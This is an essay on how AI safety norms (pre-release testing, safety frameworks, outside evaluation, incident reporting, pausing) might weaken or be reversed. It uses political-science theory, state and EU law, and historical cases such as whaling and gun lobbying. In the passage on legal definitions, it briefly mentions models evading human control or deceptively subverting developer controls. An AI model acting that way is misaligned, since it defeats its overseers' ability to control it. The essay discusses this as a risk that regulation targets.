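# Organized Backlash and the Reversibility of AI Safety Norms

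## Norms, backlash and what counts as reversal

AI safety norms are shared expectations about how the developers of advanced AI, and the governments that oversee them, should limit the serious harm it could do. One such norm is that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, should test a new model before release for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. In 2024 the UK government announced that sixteen companies, including OpenAI and xAI, had promised something close to this at a summit in Seoul. They would publish safety frameworks, which are plans for which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In extreme cases they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". They pledged to assess risks "including before deploying that model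 or system", according to the text reproduced in the forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*.

Companies can go back on pledges, and legislatures can repeal laws. Most AI safety norms are only a few years old, and organized opponents call them elitist or hostile to innovation. How would they undo a norm like the one on testing, and how would anyone notice it happening? Political scientists have studied the general problem for decades, mostly by observing how states treat rules about war, human rights and wildlife. Their vocabulary helps because everyday words like "backlash" and "collapse" cover events with different causes and effects.

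### How a norm takes hold

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink 1998), the usual starting point, defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity. The testing norm applies to frontier developers, not to a student training a small model on a laptop. It also carries what Finnemore and Sikkink call "oughtness". Many firms test their products because faulty ones lose customers, but that alone is prudence. A norm exists when others would think worse of a company for skipping the tests.

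People's sense that they ought to follow a norm can't be observed directly, but it can be inferred from the excuses they make for not following it. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which explained at length why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea. It would not have needed to explain this if there were no norm against landmines. They also note that every norm looks good to the people who promote it, including the norms that once upheld slavery. Whether the testing norm should survive is therefore a separate question from how it might end.

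Finnemore and Sikkink describe a norm's life in three stages. In the first, emergence, advocates called "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade others, usually through an organization that gives them an audience. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker appalled by the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross and won a treaty protecting the wounded. The testing norm also has advocates, some of them in the industry it would bind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for AI legislation while running Anthropic, a frontier developer.

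If enough actors adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and begins to spread fast, a second stage that Finnemore and Sikkink call a cascade. Their best case is women's suffrage. The American campaign began with the Seneca Falls convention in 1848. Twenty countries had adopted women's suffrage by 1930, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, many without pressure from a movement at home. Late adopters join because they want to look legitimate, fit in with their peers or think well of themselves. The tipping point rarely comes before about a third of countries have adopted a norm, though Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has a good theory of its timing.

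The one-third figure does not carry over well to an industry with so few leading companies. Their remark that some actors are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, is more useful. If the company with the strongest model refused to test, faithful testing by a dozen lesser developers would achieve little. A cascade of the testing norm would mean developers testing because their rivals do, and governments copying one another's laws. There are hints of such copying among three American states, though that is too few to call a cascade. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets frontier developers design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Singer and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

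The last stage is internalization, when people follow a norm without thinking about it and stop arguing over it. Few people now debate whether women should vote, for example. People often internalize norms through professional training, as when medical schools teach doctors to put life first. If a testing norm were internalized, engineers would learn it as students and no executive would think of questioning it. AI testing is some way from that stage. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House settled on a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. A month later, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still only discussing a body that would test models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

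Finnemore and Sikkink stress that many norms never reach the tipping point. They say less about norms that pass it and then decline. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) criticize the research that followed for treating established norms as more or less settled.

### Backlash and ordinary opposition

Backlash is organized opposition that seeks to undo a norm or institution, rather than amend it, and return to an earlier state. Alter and Zürn (2020), in *Theorising backlash politics*, set three criteria: the opponents have a retrograde objective, their goals or tactics are extraordinary, and their campaign has become big enough to enter mainstream public discourse.

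"Extraordinary" is hard to define. In *Backlash Against Rights*, Saffon and Benítez-Jiménez (2026) clarify it by contrasting backlash with what they call pushback. Challenging a decision in court is pushback, because the challenger accepts that the court may decide. Backlash attacks the rules themselves, typically by rewriting the procedures that produced an advance or dismantling the agency responsible for it. They also distinguish the reaction from its result, so a backlash that fails is still a backlash.

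Suppose a legislature has made the tests compulsory. It would be backlash if donors, trade groups and politicians campaigned together to end compulsory testing, close the office that reads the results and stop anyone from opening another, and if their campaign was regularly in the news. A computer scientist who shows that the tests measure the wrong thing is only a critic, and may well want more testing. A company that lobbies to have sixty days instead of thirty to file its results is only arguing about details. A company that quietly skips the tests breaks the norm but isn't asking anyone else to give it up.

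Real cases are harder to classify. A bill that repeals the testing law has a retrograde aim, but Saffon and Benítez-Jiménez would probably call it pushback because it goes through an ordinary vote. They also describe a "veiled backlash", in which people with influence inside state agencies gradually weaken a policy through steps that look like routine legal business. That fits badly with Alter and Zürn's requirement of public prominence. The political scientist Johanna Speyer objects more broadly that Alter and Zürn's definition is hardly distinguishable from existing concepts of resistance, especially norm contestation. Speyer seems to be right about borderline cases, but the retrograde aim still helps to identify backlash. As a rough check, opponents who would be satisfied by a better-drafted version of the norm are not engaged in backlash.

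### Disputes over application and over validity

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann distinguish between two kinds of argument about norms. A dispute over application is about whether a norm covers a particular situation and what it requires there. A dispute over validity is about whether the norm should bind anyone. *Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) describes a validity dispute as one that questions whether the norm should regulate a class of situations in general.

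One invented objection to the testing norm concerns its application: "Only our own engineers will use this model. We have not released it, so the tests can wait." Another invented objection concerns its validity: "Nobody should demand tests for dangers that may never appear. Developers should release what they like, and the courts can deal with any damage."

Supporters of testing can answer the engineers' employer without abandoning the norm. The Seoul pledge already asks companies to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", and the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during a model's development. The dispute might well end with a more specific norm that developers test a model before using it internally. That revision would not satisfy someone who denies that developers have any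 obligation to test.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann give an example of a dispute that made a norm more precise. In 2005 the members of the United Nations agreed on a "responsibility to protect", under which each state must shield its people from genocide and similar atrocities, and other states should step in if it massively fails. When a tropical storm struck Myanmar and the ruling junta turned away foreign help, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, called for states to apply the norm. Other states refused, which made it clear that natural disasters fall outside the norm unless the government is responsible for massive injury to its population.

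*Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation* (Stimmer, 2025) lists impasse, neglect and mere recognition of the norm, along with clarification, as possible endings to such arguments. In this account, the ending depends on whether the parties come to agree on the justification, the action it calls for, or both.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect more disputes over how a norm applies when it is vague, and when it requires people to act rather than refrain. The testing norm is both vague and a demand for action, since people can disagree about what counts as "dangerous", "release" and even "test". Frequent disputes about what it covers are therefore not in themselves a sign that the norm is weakening. Disputes over whether the norm is valid are more worrying, because Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) found in *International Norm Disputes* that norms tend to weaken when challenged in this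 way.

However, Lesch and colleagues warn that an argument about how a norm applies may conceal a deeper challenge to it or gradually hollow it out. A developer might say that its new model is only an update of one it has already tested. That could be true, but if the developer says it of every model for five years, the norm no longer covers anything, even though nobody has openly opposed it.

Disputes over how a norm applies can also turn into rejection of the norm itself. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, and for years the disputes were about its exemptions, such as what counted as whaling for science. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann found that from the 1990s on, more and more governments rejected the ban outright. Some objected to Western environmentalists deciding what the rest of the world could eat.

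### Breaking a norm and ending it

People often break norms without ending them. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider a norm stable as long as those it binds still describe a breach as a breach and compliance stays fairly high. They suggest that American violations of the ban on torture might even strengthen the ban, if the United States defends its conduct as a valid exemption or other states condemn that conduct.

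A developer might rush out an untested model, say that a rival's launch forced it to, and promise to run the tests next week. If competitors and officials call the release reckless, everyone involved, including the developer, is still upholding the norm. If instead no one comments and the next company also releases an untested model, the norm is dying even though no one has repealed it.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann accept, however, that constant non-compliance will eventually destroy a norm, because people stop trusting one another to keep it. McKeown, whose 2009 work they cite, was more pessimistic, holding that a norm loses some of its standing just by being publicly challenged, even when its defenders win the argument.

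The opposite mistake is to take continued testing as evidence that the norm survives. Developers might keep testing because their insurers insist on it, long after anyone thought they had a duty to. Largely for this reason, Finnemore and Sikkink separate the existence of a norm from the behavior it is supposed to explain. A count of how many companies test can therefore overstate or understate support for the norm.

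### Degrees of reversal

Reversal is the loss of a norm's force. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) lists several criteria scholars use to judge a norm's strength, including its legal character, its place in institutions, compliance, implementation and "concordance", roughly how far the parties still endorse it in what they say. A norm can weaken on one of these and not on the others, so reversal can be partial. The table orders degrees of reversal from the mildest to the most complete. The examples about testing are invented, and those about whaling come from Deitelhoff and Zimmermann.

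| Degree | The testing norm | The whaling ban |
|---|---|---|
| Less compliance | A developer skips the tests for some models but still says that testing is right | Norway (1993) and Iceland (2006) resume commercial hunting on a small scale |
| Reinterpretation | "Testing" comes to mean a form that the developer fills in | Japan presents its Antarctic hunts as scientific research |
| Exceptions | Models for military customers need no tests | Norway and Iceland rely on formal objections to the ban |
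| Loss of enforcement | Companies file results, but no one reads them or penalizes a false one | Other states shame the whaling countries less than before |
| Replacement by a rival norm | "Release early and fix problems later" becomes the mark of a responsible company | Nordic whaling countries set up a commission of their own, built on sustainable use |
| Repeal or exit | A legislature repeals the testing law, or a company withdraws its pledge | Canada leaves the whaling commission in 1982 and Iceland in 1992 |

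The order reflects how much of the norm remains, and events need not follow it. Iceland left the whaling commission, then rejoined in 2002 with an objection to the moratorium, so its exit came before its exception. Japan insisted for decades that its hunts were legal under the commission's rules before it left in 2019. The Nordic countries' commission never became a serious rival to the whaling commission.

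A lower place in the table does not always mean more damage. If the leading developer quietly decided that a questionnaire counts as a test, that would probably matter more than a repeal in a state where no frontier developer works. Some exceptions do no harm. Indigenous communities that claim whaling quotas, for example, appeal to the commission's own decisions and do not question the ban. A norm can also move far down the table without any backlash, because the people who were supposed to enforce it lost interest.

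## How firmly AI safety norms are established

Besides testing their models, frontier developers are expected to publish a safety framework, let outsiders evaluate their models, report serious incidents and pause when their safeguards fall short. Some of these norms are better established than others. For instance, California can fine a large developer that publishes no framework, but it doesn't require anyone to pause.

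### Where the norms come from

Governments first addressed AI safety together in November 2023, at a summit the UK hosted at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They affirmed that developers of the most capable systems bear "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they can meet partly through safety testing. They merely encouraged developers to be open about their plans for handling dangerous abilities. The declaration is not binding, and the legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa calls it a political commitment in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*.

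At the Seoul summit six months later, companies made promises in their own names. AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the original signatories, which came from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. The UK government had added more organizations to the list by February 2025.

Legislatures followed with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which place their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These companies have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, counting affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Both laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve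 a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading human control.

The European Union's AI Act obliges makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives them a recognized way to show that they comply. Companies that decline to sign the code still have to obey the Act.

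The table lists the main provisions as of December 2026. Its sources are GovBuddy's copy of *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
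|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| Outside evaluation | Developer discloses how far outsiders took part | Same as California | AI Office can request access to a model |
| Power to stop a release on safety grounds | None | None | AI Office can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
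| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### Publishing a safety framework

A minister told the UK Parliament that the British government had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. The companies that signed the Seoul pledge gave themselves until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish theirs, but the pledge didn't assign anyone to check whether they did. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (RUSI, 2025) reports that the French organizers left the companies' follow-up out of the Paris program.

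California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how they decide that a model has become dangerous, what protections they then apply, and how they guard unreleased models against theft. They must also follow the framework, and the attorney general can sue if they don't. New York copied these duties almost word for word. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, but its framework requirement doesn't start until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers release the same models across the country.

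In California and New York, each developer sets its own danger thresholds and may loosen them if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. A developer can therefore legally withdraw a safety promise, but must do so publicly. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends starting with transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument for flexible rules, but they are also easy to weaken.

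American fines also add little to the cost of abandoning safety norms. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion. The EU's maximum for a company with €10 billion in annual revenue would be €300 million, or 3%.

Signatures on the EU code give a rough measure of support. The European Commission lists eight of the sixteen original Seoul companies as signatories of the full code, and xAI as a signatory of only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the rules stifle innovation, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. The other six companies that have not signed are G42, Inflection AI, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Some of them may have no model in Europe advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply, so a missing signature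 is weak evidence that a company rejects the norm.

Publishing a framework is the most established of the five norms, though it is probably still early in its cascade among companies. Developers in six countries promised at Seoul to publish one, and others joined them. California's legislators called this "an industry best practice" before requiring it. The norm still needs enforcement, because the same legislators found some developers' disclosures inconsistent and insufficient.

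### Testing for dangerous abilities before release

The companies that made commitments in Seoul agreed that their risk assessments should consider what a model can do, where people will use it and how well its safeguards work. This requires more than running the model through a set of questions.

California's SB 53 requires testing only indirectly. By the time a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, which means it must have done some assessment. But the law doesn't name any tests or set a pass mark, so a developer with an undemanding framework could run undemanding tests and still comply.

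New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*. The legislature replaced that text in 2026. The version that will take effect, given in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), does not include this requirement.

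SB 53 does settle one dispute over application. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and their frameworks must explain how they assess that risk. The developer imagined earlier would have to explain why it put off testing a model for internal use.

In Europe the AI Office can examine a model itself. It prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it has held with developers since 2025, and to use its formal powers only if these fail. This may work well with companies that want to comply, but it means outsiders will see few of the disagreements.

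The general duty to test is near its tipping point, slightly behind the duty to publish a framework. Developers and legislators widely accept that someone should test a frontier model before its public release, but they have not agreed on which tests to run, how thorough the tests should be or what result should count as a failure.

### Letting outsiders evaluate models

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement issued at the end of the Bletchley summit, says that government and company leaders recognized the importance of working together on outside testing. Four major developers agreed to give the UK's new AI Safety Institute access to their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). That is a poor record,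 though the institute was only about six months old at the time.

Access has improved since. Rachovitsa counts eight government institutes of this kind and says the British one, the only one with ample resources, has secured partnerships with leading developers. Such partnerships are voluntary, so a company can still decide who sees its model and when.

Legislators have repeatedly tried to make outside audits mandatory. The California State Assembly's *SB 53*, an analysis of a July 2025 draft, describes a requirement for annual outside audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law instead requires developers only to disclose how they use third parties and how far those third parties took part in assessing each new model. A developer can apparently comply by reporting that none took part. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute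 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts that New York's bill also began with an audit requirement but lost it before the governor acted.

Illinois succeeded where the other two states had not, becoming the first to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors will check whether a developer complied with the law, which is not quite the same as checking whether its model is safe. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the EU's AI Office can go further and commission independent evaluations that include access to source code.

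Outside evaluation is therefore late in the emergence stage. It has advocates, government institutes and the beginnings of legal support. But two of the three state legislatures that considered compulsory audits backed away from them, and no state frontier AI law in the United States requires developers to allow outside evaluation in 2026.

### Reporting serious incidents

Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul commitments promise to tell governments about serious AI incidents. The companies that signed in Seoul pledged only to "work toward information sharing" and to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. The norm of reporting serious incidents to governments began in law.

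California's SB 53 gives a developer fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) sets a seventy-two-hour limit. Both states shorten the deadline to twenty-four hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

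The American definitions are narrow. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Only one of the four categories clearly covers near misses. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The narrowness was deliberate. A later analysis by the California State Assembly lists, among the changes to the bill, limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause harm.

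Nobody outside government can yet tell how well developers comply. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records laws. California's office must produce anonymized summaries starting in January 2027, and New York's must do so a year later. Until then, a lack of publicly known incidents could mean that nothing has happened or that nobody has reported it. Employees are one check on compliance, since SB 53 forbids developers to punish safety staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

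New York was still hiring staff to oversee AI in the fall of 2026. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On November 17, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

Incident reporting is still in the emergence stage, despite its legal backing. In the United States it depends mostly on two recent statutes, one of which is not yet in force, and developers have made no common pledge to report incidents. If both statutes disappeared, developers would have less reason to feel bound by this norm than by those on frameworks or testing, which they promised before any state required them.

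### Pausing when safeguards fall short

The strongest part of the Seoul text is the promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if a company cannot bring its risk below a level the company has declared intolerable in advance. Each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model exceeds it. Twenty-seven nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), but California and New York still let developers set their own.

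New York came closest to a legal duty. In December 2025, Hochul signed an act that prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". She signed on condition that the legislature amend the act, and the amendments removed the ban, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The original act was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, and Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, so the ban appears to have been in force for about eight days.

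The remaining restriction in state law is indirect. If a developer commits in its framework to withholding a dangerous model, releasing that model anyway violates SB 53, but the developer could avoid a violation by rewriting the framework first. Among these jurisdictions, only the EU has given an official body, the AI Office, the power to seek a model's withdrawal, and the office has held that power only since August 2026.

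Companies have been reluctant to go beyond their own promises. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not commit to automatically blocking the release of models that had not passed independent safety tests, according to the Taiwanese news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). A company could believe in pausing and still refuse to let an outside test decide when to do it. But all four had signed the Seoul text, and an outside test is the obvious way to make a promise to pause credible. Pausing is the least established of the five norms and has only just begun to emerge.

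### Norms or company policies?

A skeptic could argue that most of this is company policy. Each company writes the framework that is supposed to restrain it, and the Seoul text lets signatories change their approach as long as they explain why. Self-interest could account for the rest, because developers want to avoid a disaster and head off stricter laws. 張 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year, then declared their support a month after Hochul signed it, by which time she had secured the softer version. On this view, companies accept norms that place little burden on them and would drop those norms if the burden grew.

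People treat AI companies' safety promises as more than internal policy. Rivals signed the same text at the Seoul summit, and xAI accepted the safety chapter of the EU code while declining the other two. When companies fell short, others noticed. Politico counted which developers had given Britain's AI safety institute access, Computer Weekly asked the government what it would do about it, and New York council members pressed the companies about changing their position on the RAISE Act.

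Imitation is the weaker evidence in that reply, since companies may copy one another to please the same regulators. Public criticism is better evidence of a shared expectation, but in these cases it came from journalists and politicians. Criticism from rival developers would count for more, because it would show that developers hold one another to the norm. Officials have not always joined in the criticism. The British government answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the missing access.

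The reply to the skeptic is convincing for publishing frameworks and for testing, which companies jointly promised and legislators then treated as standard practice. It is only partly convincing for outside evaluation, because critics clearly expected access but most of the companies concerned were slow to give it. The skeptic has the better case on pausing, at least until a developer holds back a valuable model under its framework or angers its competitors by failing to do so.

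## How opponents of a norm organize

Developers lobbied against New York's RAISE Act for a year before the legislature softened it. Lobbyists hired to fight one bill usually move on once it passes or fails, but weakening a norm over many years requires lasting opposition. Scattered objectors first have to see a rule, even one made far away, as a threat to themselves. Somebody must then pay for a permanent organization that watches for new proposals and recruits allies, including people who dislike the norm for unrelated reasons. The organization also has to choose where to fight, since a cause that keeps losing votes may still win where a few friendly officials can block a decision. The international fight over guns shows how such opposition forms.

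### Rival networks in the fight over guns

When Australia tightened its gun laws in the early 1990s, the head of an Australian sport shooters' association visited the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun lobby, and asked for help setting up an international forum. As Avant recounts in *Governance Shifts in Security*, the NRA and its affiliates founded one in 1993. In 1997 they added the World Forum on the Future of Sport Shooting Activities to resist gun control at the United Nations. Australian law did not apply to American gun owners, so the NRA had to explain why they should care, and it argued that restrictions spread from country to country. Before Brazil held a referendum on gun sales in 2005, one NRA member warned that "America will be next" if gun control won there.

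Supporters of gun control organized across borders too. In 1999 they formed the International Action Network on Small Arms, hoping for a treaty like the one campaigners had just won against landmines. By 2005 it had more than 500 member organizations, according to The Nation's *As Brazil Votes to Ban Guns, NRA Joins the Fight*.

The political scientist Clifford Bob used this case to argue that rival networks fight with much the same methods. In *Packing heat* (2010), Bob complains that scholars had mostly studied the groups promoting new policies and overlooked the opponents who fight them at every stage. According to Bloomfield's summary of Bob's later book in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (2015), both sides build broad coalitions, seek out favorable forums, try to win over members of the opposing camp and smear their enemies. In the Illiberalism Studies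 Program's *Ten Years After the Global Right Wing* (2022), Bob recalls an unlikely coalition of American Christian conservatives and Islamic organizations, who worked together at the UN because both opposed gay rights.

The gun groups got most of what they wanted from the UN. A conference in 2001 produced only a nonbinding program on small arms, and a review conference in 2006 ended without extending it. Bob (2012), in *Shootout at United Nations Plaza*, holds the gun groups responsible for much of this, and notes that their representatives sat on the American delegation. Avant also blames other governments. China objected to language on human rights, Arab governments worried about transparency, and some countries that make no weapons wanted to be free to buy them. Because so many governments were already reluctant, the gun groups could achieve a lot by winning over one powerful delegation.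 Supporters of arms control won a binding Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, but some of its provisions on small arms are weaker than those of the 2001 program, and the United States signed it without ratifying it.

In Brazil, early polls showed 60 to 80 percent support for banning gun sales to civilians, but about 64 percent voted against the ban in a 2005 referendum. JURIST's *Brazil votes to keep gun sales legal in historic first referendum* (2005) reports that an advertising blitz appeared to have turned voters against it. A Brazilian group had invited an NRA lobbyist to São Paulo in 2003, and activists said that the ban's opponents simply translated NRA material. One advertisement warned that police could take seven minutes to arrive, which a researcher in Brazil thought was an underestimate. Each side accused the other of importing its campaign, and the NRA denied funding anyone. Aidnography's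 *The Global Right Wing and the Clash of World Politics (Book review)* (2012) quotes Bob's conclusion that the contest's "primary sources are national." Foreign advice probably made the local opposition more effective, but did not create it.

The NRA also punished allies that compromised. In 2000 the gunmaker Smith & Wesson agreed with the Clinton administration to adopt safer designs and to require background checks at gun shows. The NRA organized a boycott, and the company's sales fell sharply. A coordinating group that can punish its allies this way gives every one of them a reason not to compromise.

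### Who has the advantage when a norm is young

In Bob's account, rival groups look almost interchangeable. Bloomfield objects that this misses the advantage of defending existing rules, and calls the defenders "norm antipreneurs." Norm advocates have to show both that the present arrangement does harm and that their new norm would work better. An antipreneur can win by defeating either claim, first by calling the danger exaggerated and, if that fails, by pointing out flaws in an untested solution. Most people stick with a familiar arrangement unless it fails catastrophically. Institutions often make change harder still by allowing vetoes or requiring supermajorities.

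The whaling commission shows how the advantage can change hands. It takes three quarters of the members to alter the catch quotas, which at first protected the whaling countries. Their opponents recruited new members, membership grew from 17 in 1979 to 39 in 1982, and the moratorium passed. The same rule now protects the moratorium. When Bloomfield wrote, the 89 members were split about evenly, so Japan would have needed roughly ninety new allies to reach three quarters. (Bloomfield says about 45, but that would give Japan only two thirds.)

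Opponents of a new norm usually have the advantage, because the norm is not yet the status quo. This complicates the view of Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, who are fairly unworried by disputes over how a norm applies. Bloomfield argues that a new norm gains strength from precedents, so opponents who block each attempt to apply it can keep it weak without openly rejecting it.

Whether supporters or opponents of an AI safety norm have the advantage now depends on the norm and the place. Where no law requires developers to pause, opponents of such a duty need only block new bills. In California, a developer that wants to stop publishing its safety framework altogether needs the law to change. Congress could do this through preemption, by passing a law that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) notes that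 the Senate has already removed one such provision. The procedural hurdles that once helped opponents of AI regulation now partly protect the state laws. That protection is weak, since California's law has been in force for less than a year and New York's has yet to take effect.

### The campaign against SB 1047

In 2024 the status quo still favored the opponents. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down, and it would have held them liable if they failed in these duties. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener described the bill as "light-touch" and in line with voluntary commitments that companies such as OpenAI had already made.

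OpenAI still opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it would slow progress and that AI regulation should be left to the federal government, according to The Verge. Meta said the bill would deter innovation, and Google said it would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. More than 130 startup founders joined Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups, in a letter warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech," according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

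Business groups and politicians opposed California's SB 1047 for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024) agreed that efforts to regulate AI safety were "critical," but objected to liability "regardless of culpability" and to mandatory shutdown controls. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) argued that the state should regulate the misuse of models, not their development. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), several members of Congress wrote that the science of AI safety was still in its infancy and that the bill focused on extreme dangers while largely ignoring present ones such as deepfakes.

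These objections are too different to form a single policy. The Chamber accepted the norm but disputed the means, while NetChoice's argument would rule out almost any safety duty on developers. A letter from free-market and technology trade groups, published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, even expressed regret that the bill no longer guaranteed CalCompute, a project to give researchers access to cloud computing. The opponents would have had to settle such differences to write a law together, but they could ignore them when asking for a veto.

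The bill also had influential supporters. Three nonprofits sponsored it, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers backed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Anthropic had reservations about an early version, but after amendments its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs."

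Once the legislature had passed the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom had to decide whether to sign it. The opponents included wealthy investors such as Marc Andreessen and Ron Conway, a longtime Newsom supporter. They hired prominent lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to the governor, according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, and the legislature would have needed a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. The lobbying may not have caused the veto, since Newsom had his own reasons to protect an industry in which 32 of the top 50 companies were based in his state.

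The campaign was not backlash in the strict sense, because its members were trying to stop a new duty rather than undo an existing one. Their victory was also brief, since California passed SB 53, with lighter duties, a year later. They also faced the prospect of fighting similar bills in state after state.

### Leading the Future

In August 2025 some of the same people formed a permanent opposition organization, the super PAC Leading the Future. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. According to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the group and its affiliates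 said they had raised more than $140 million by April 2026.

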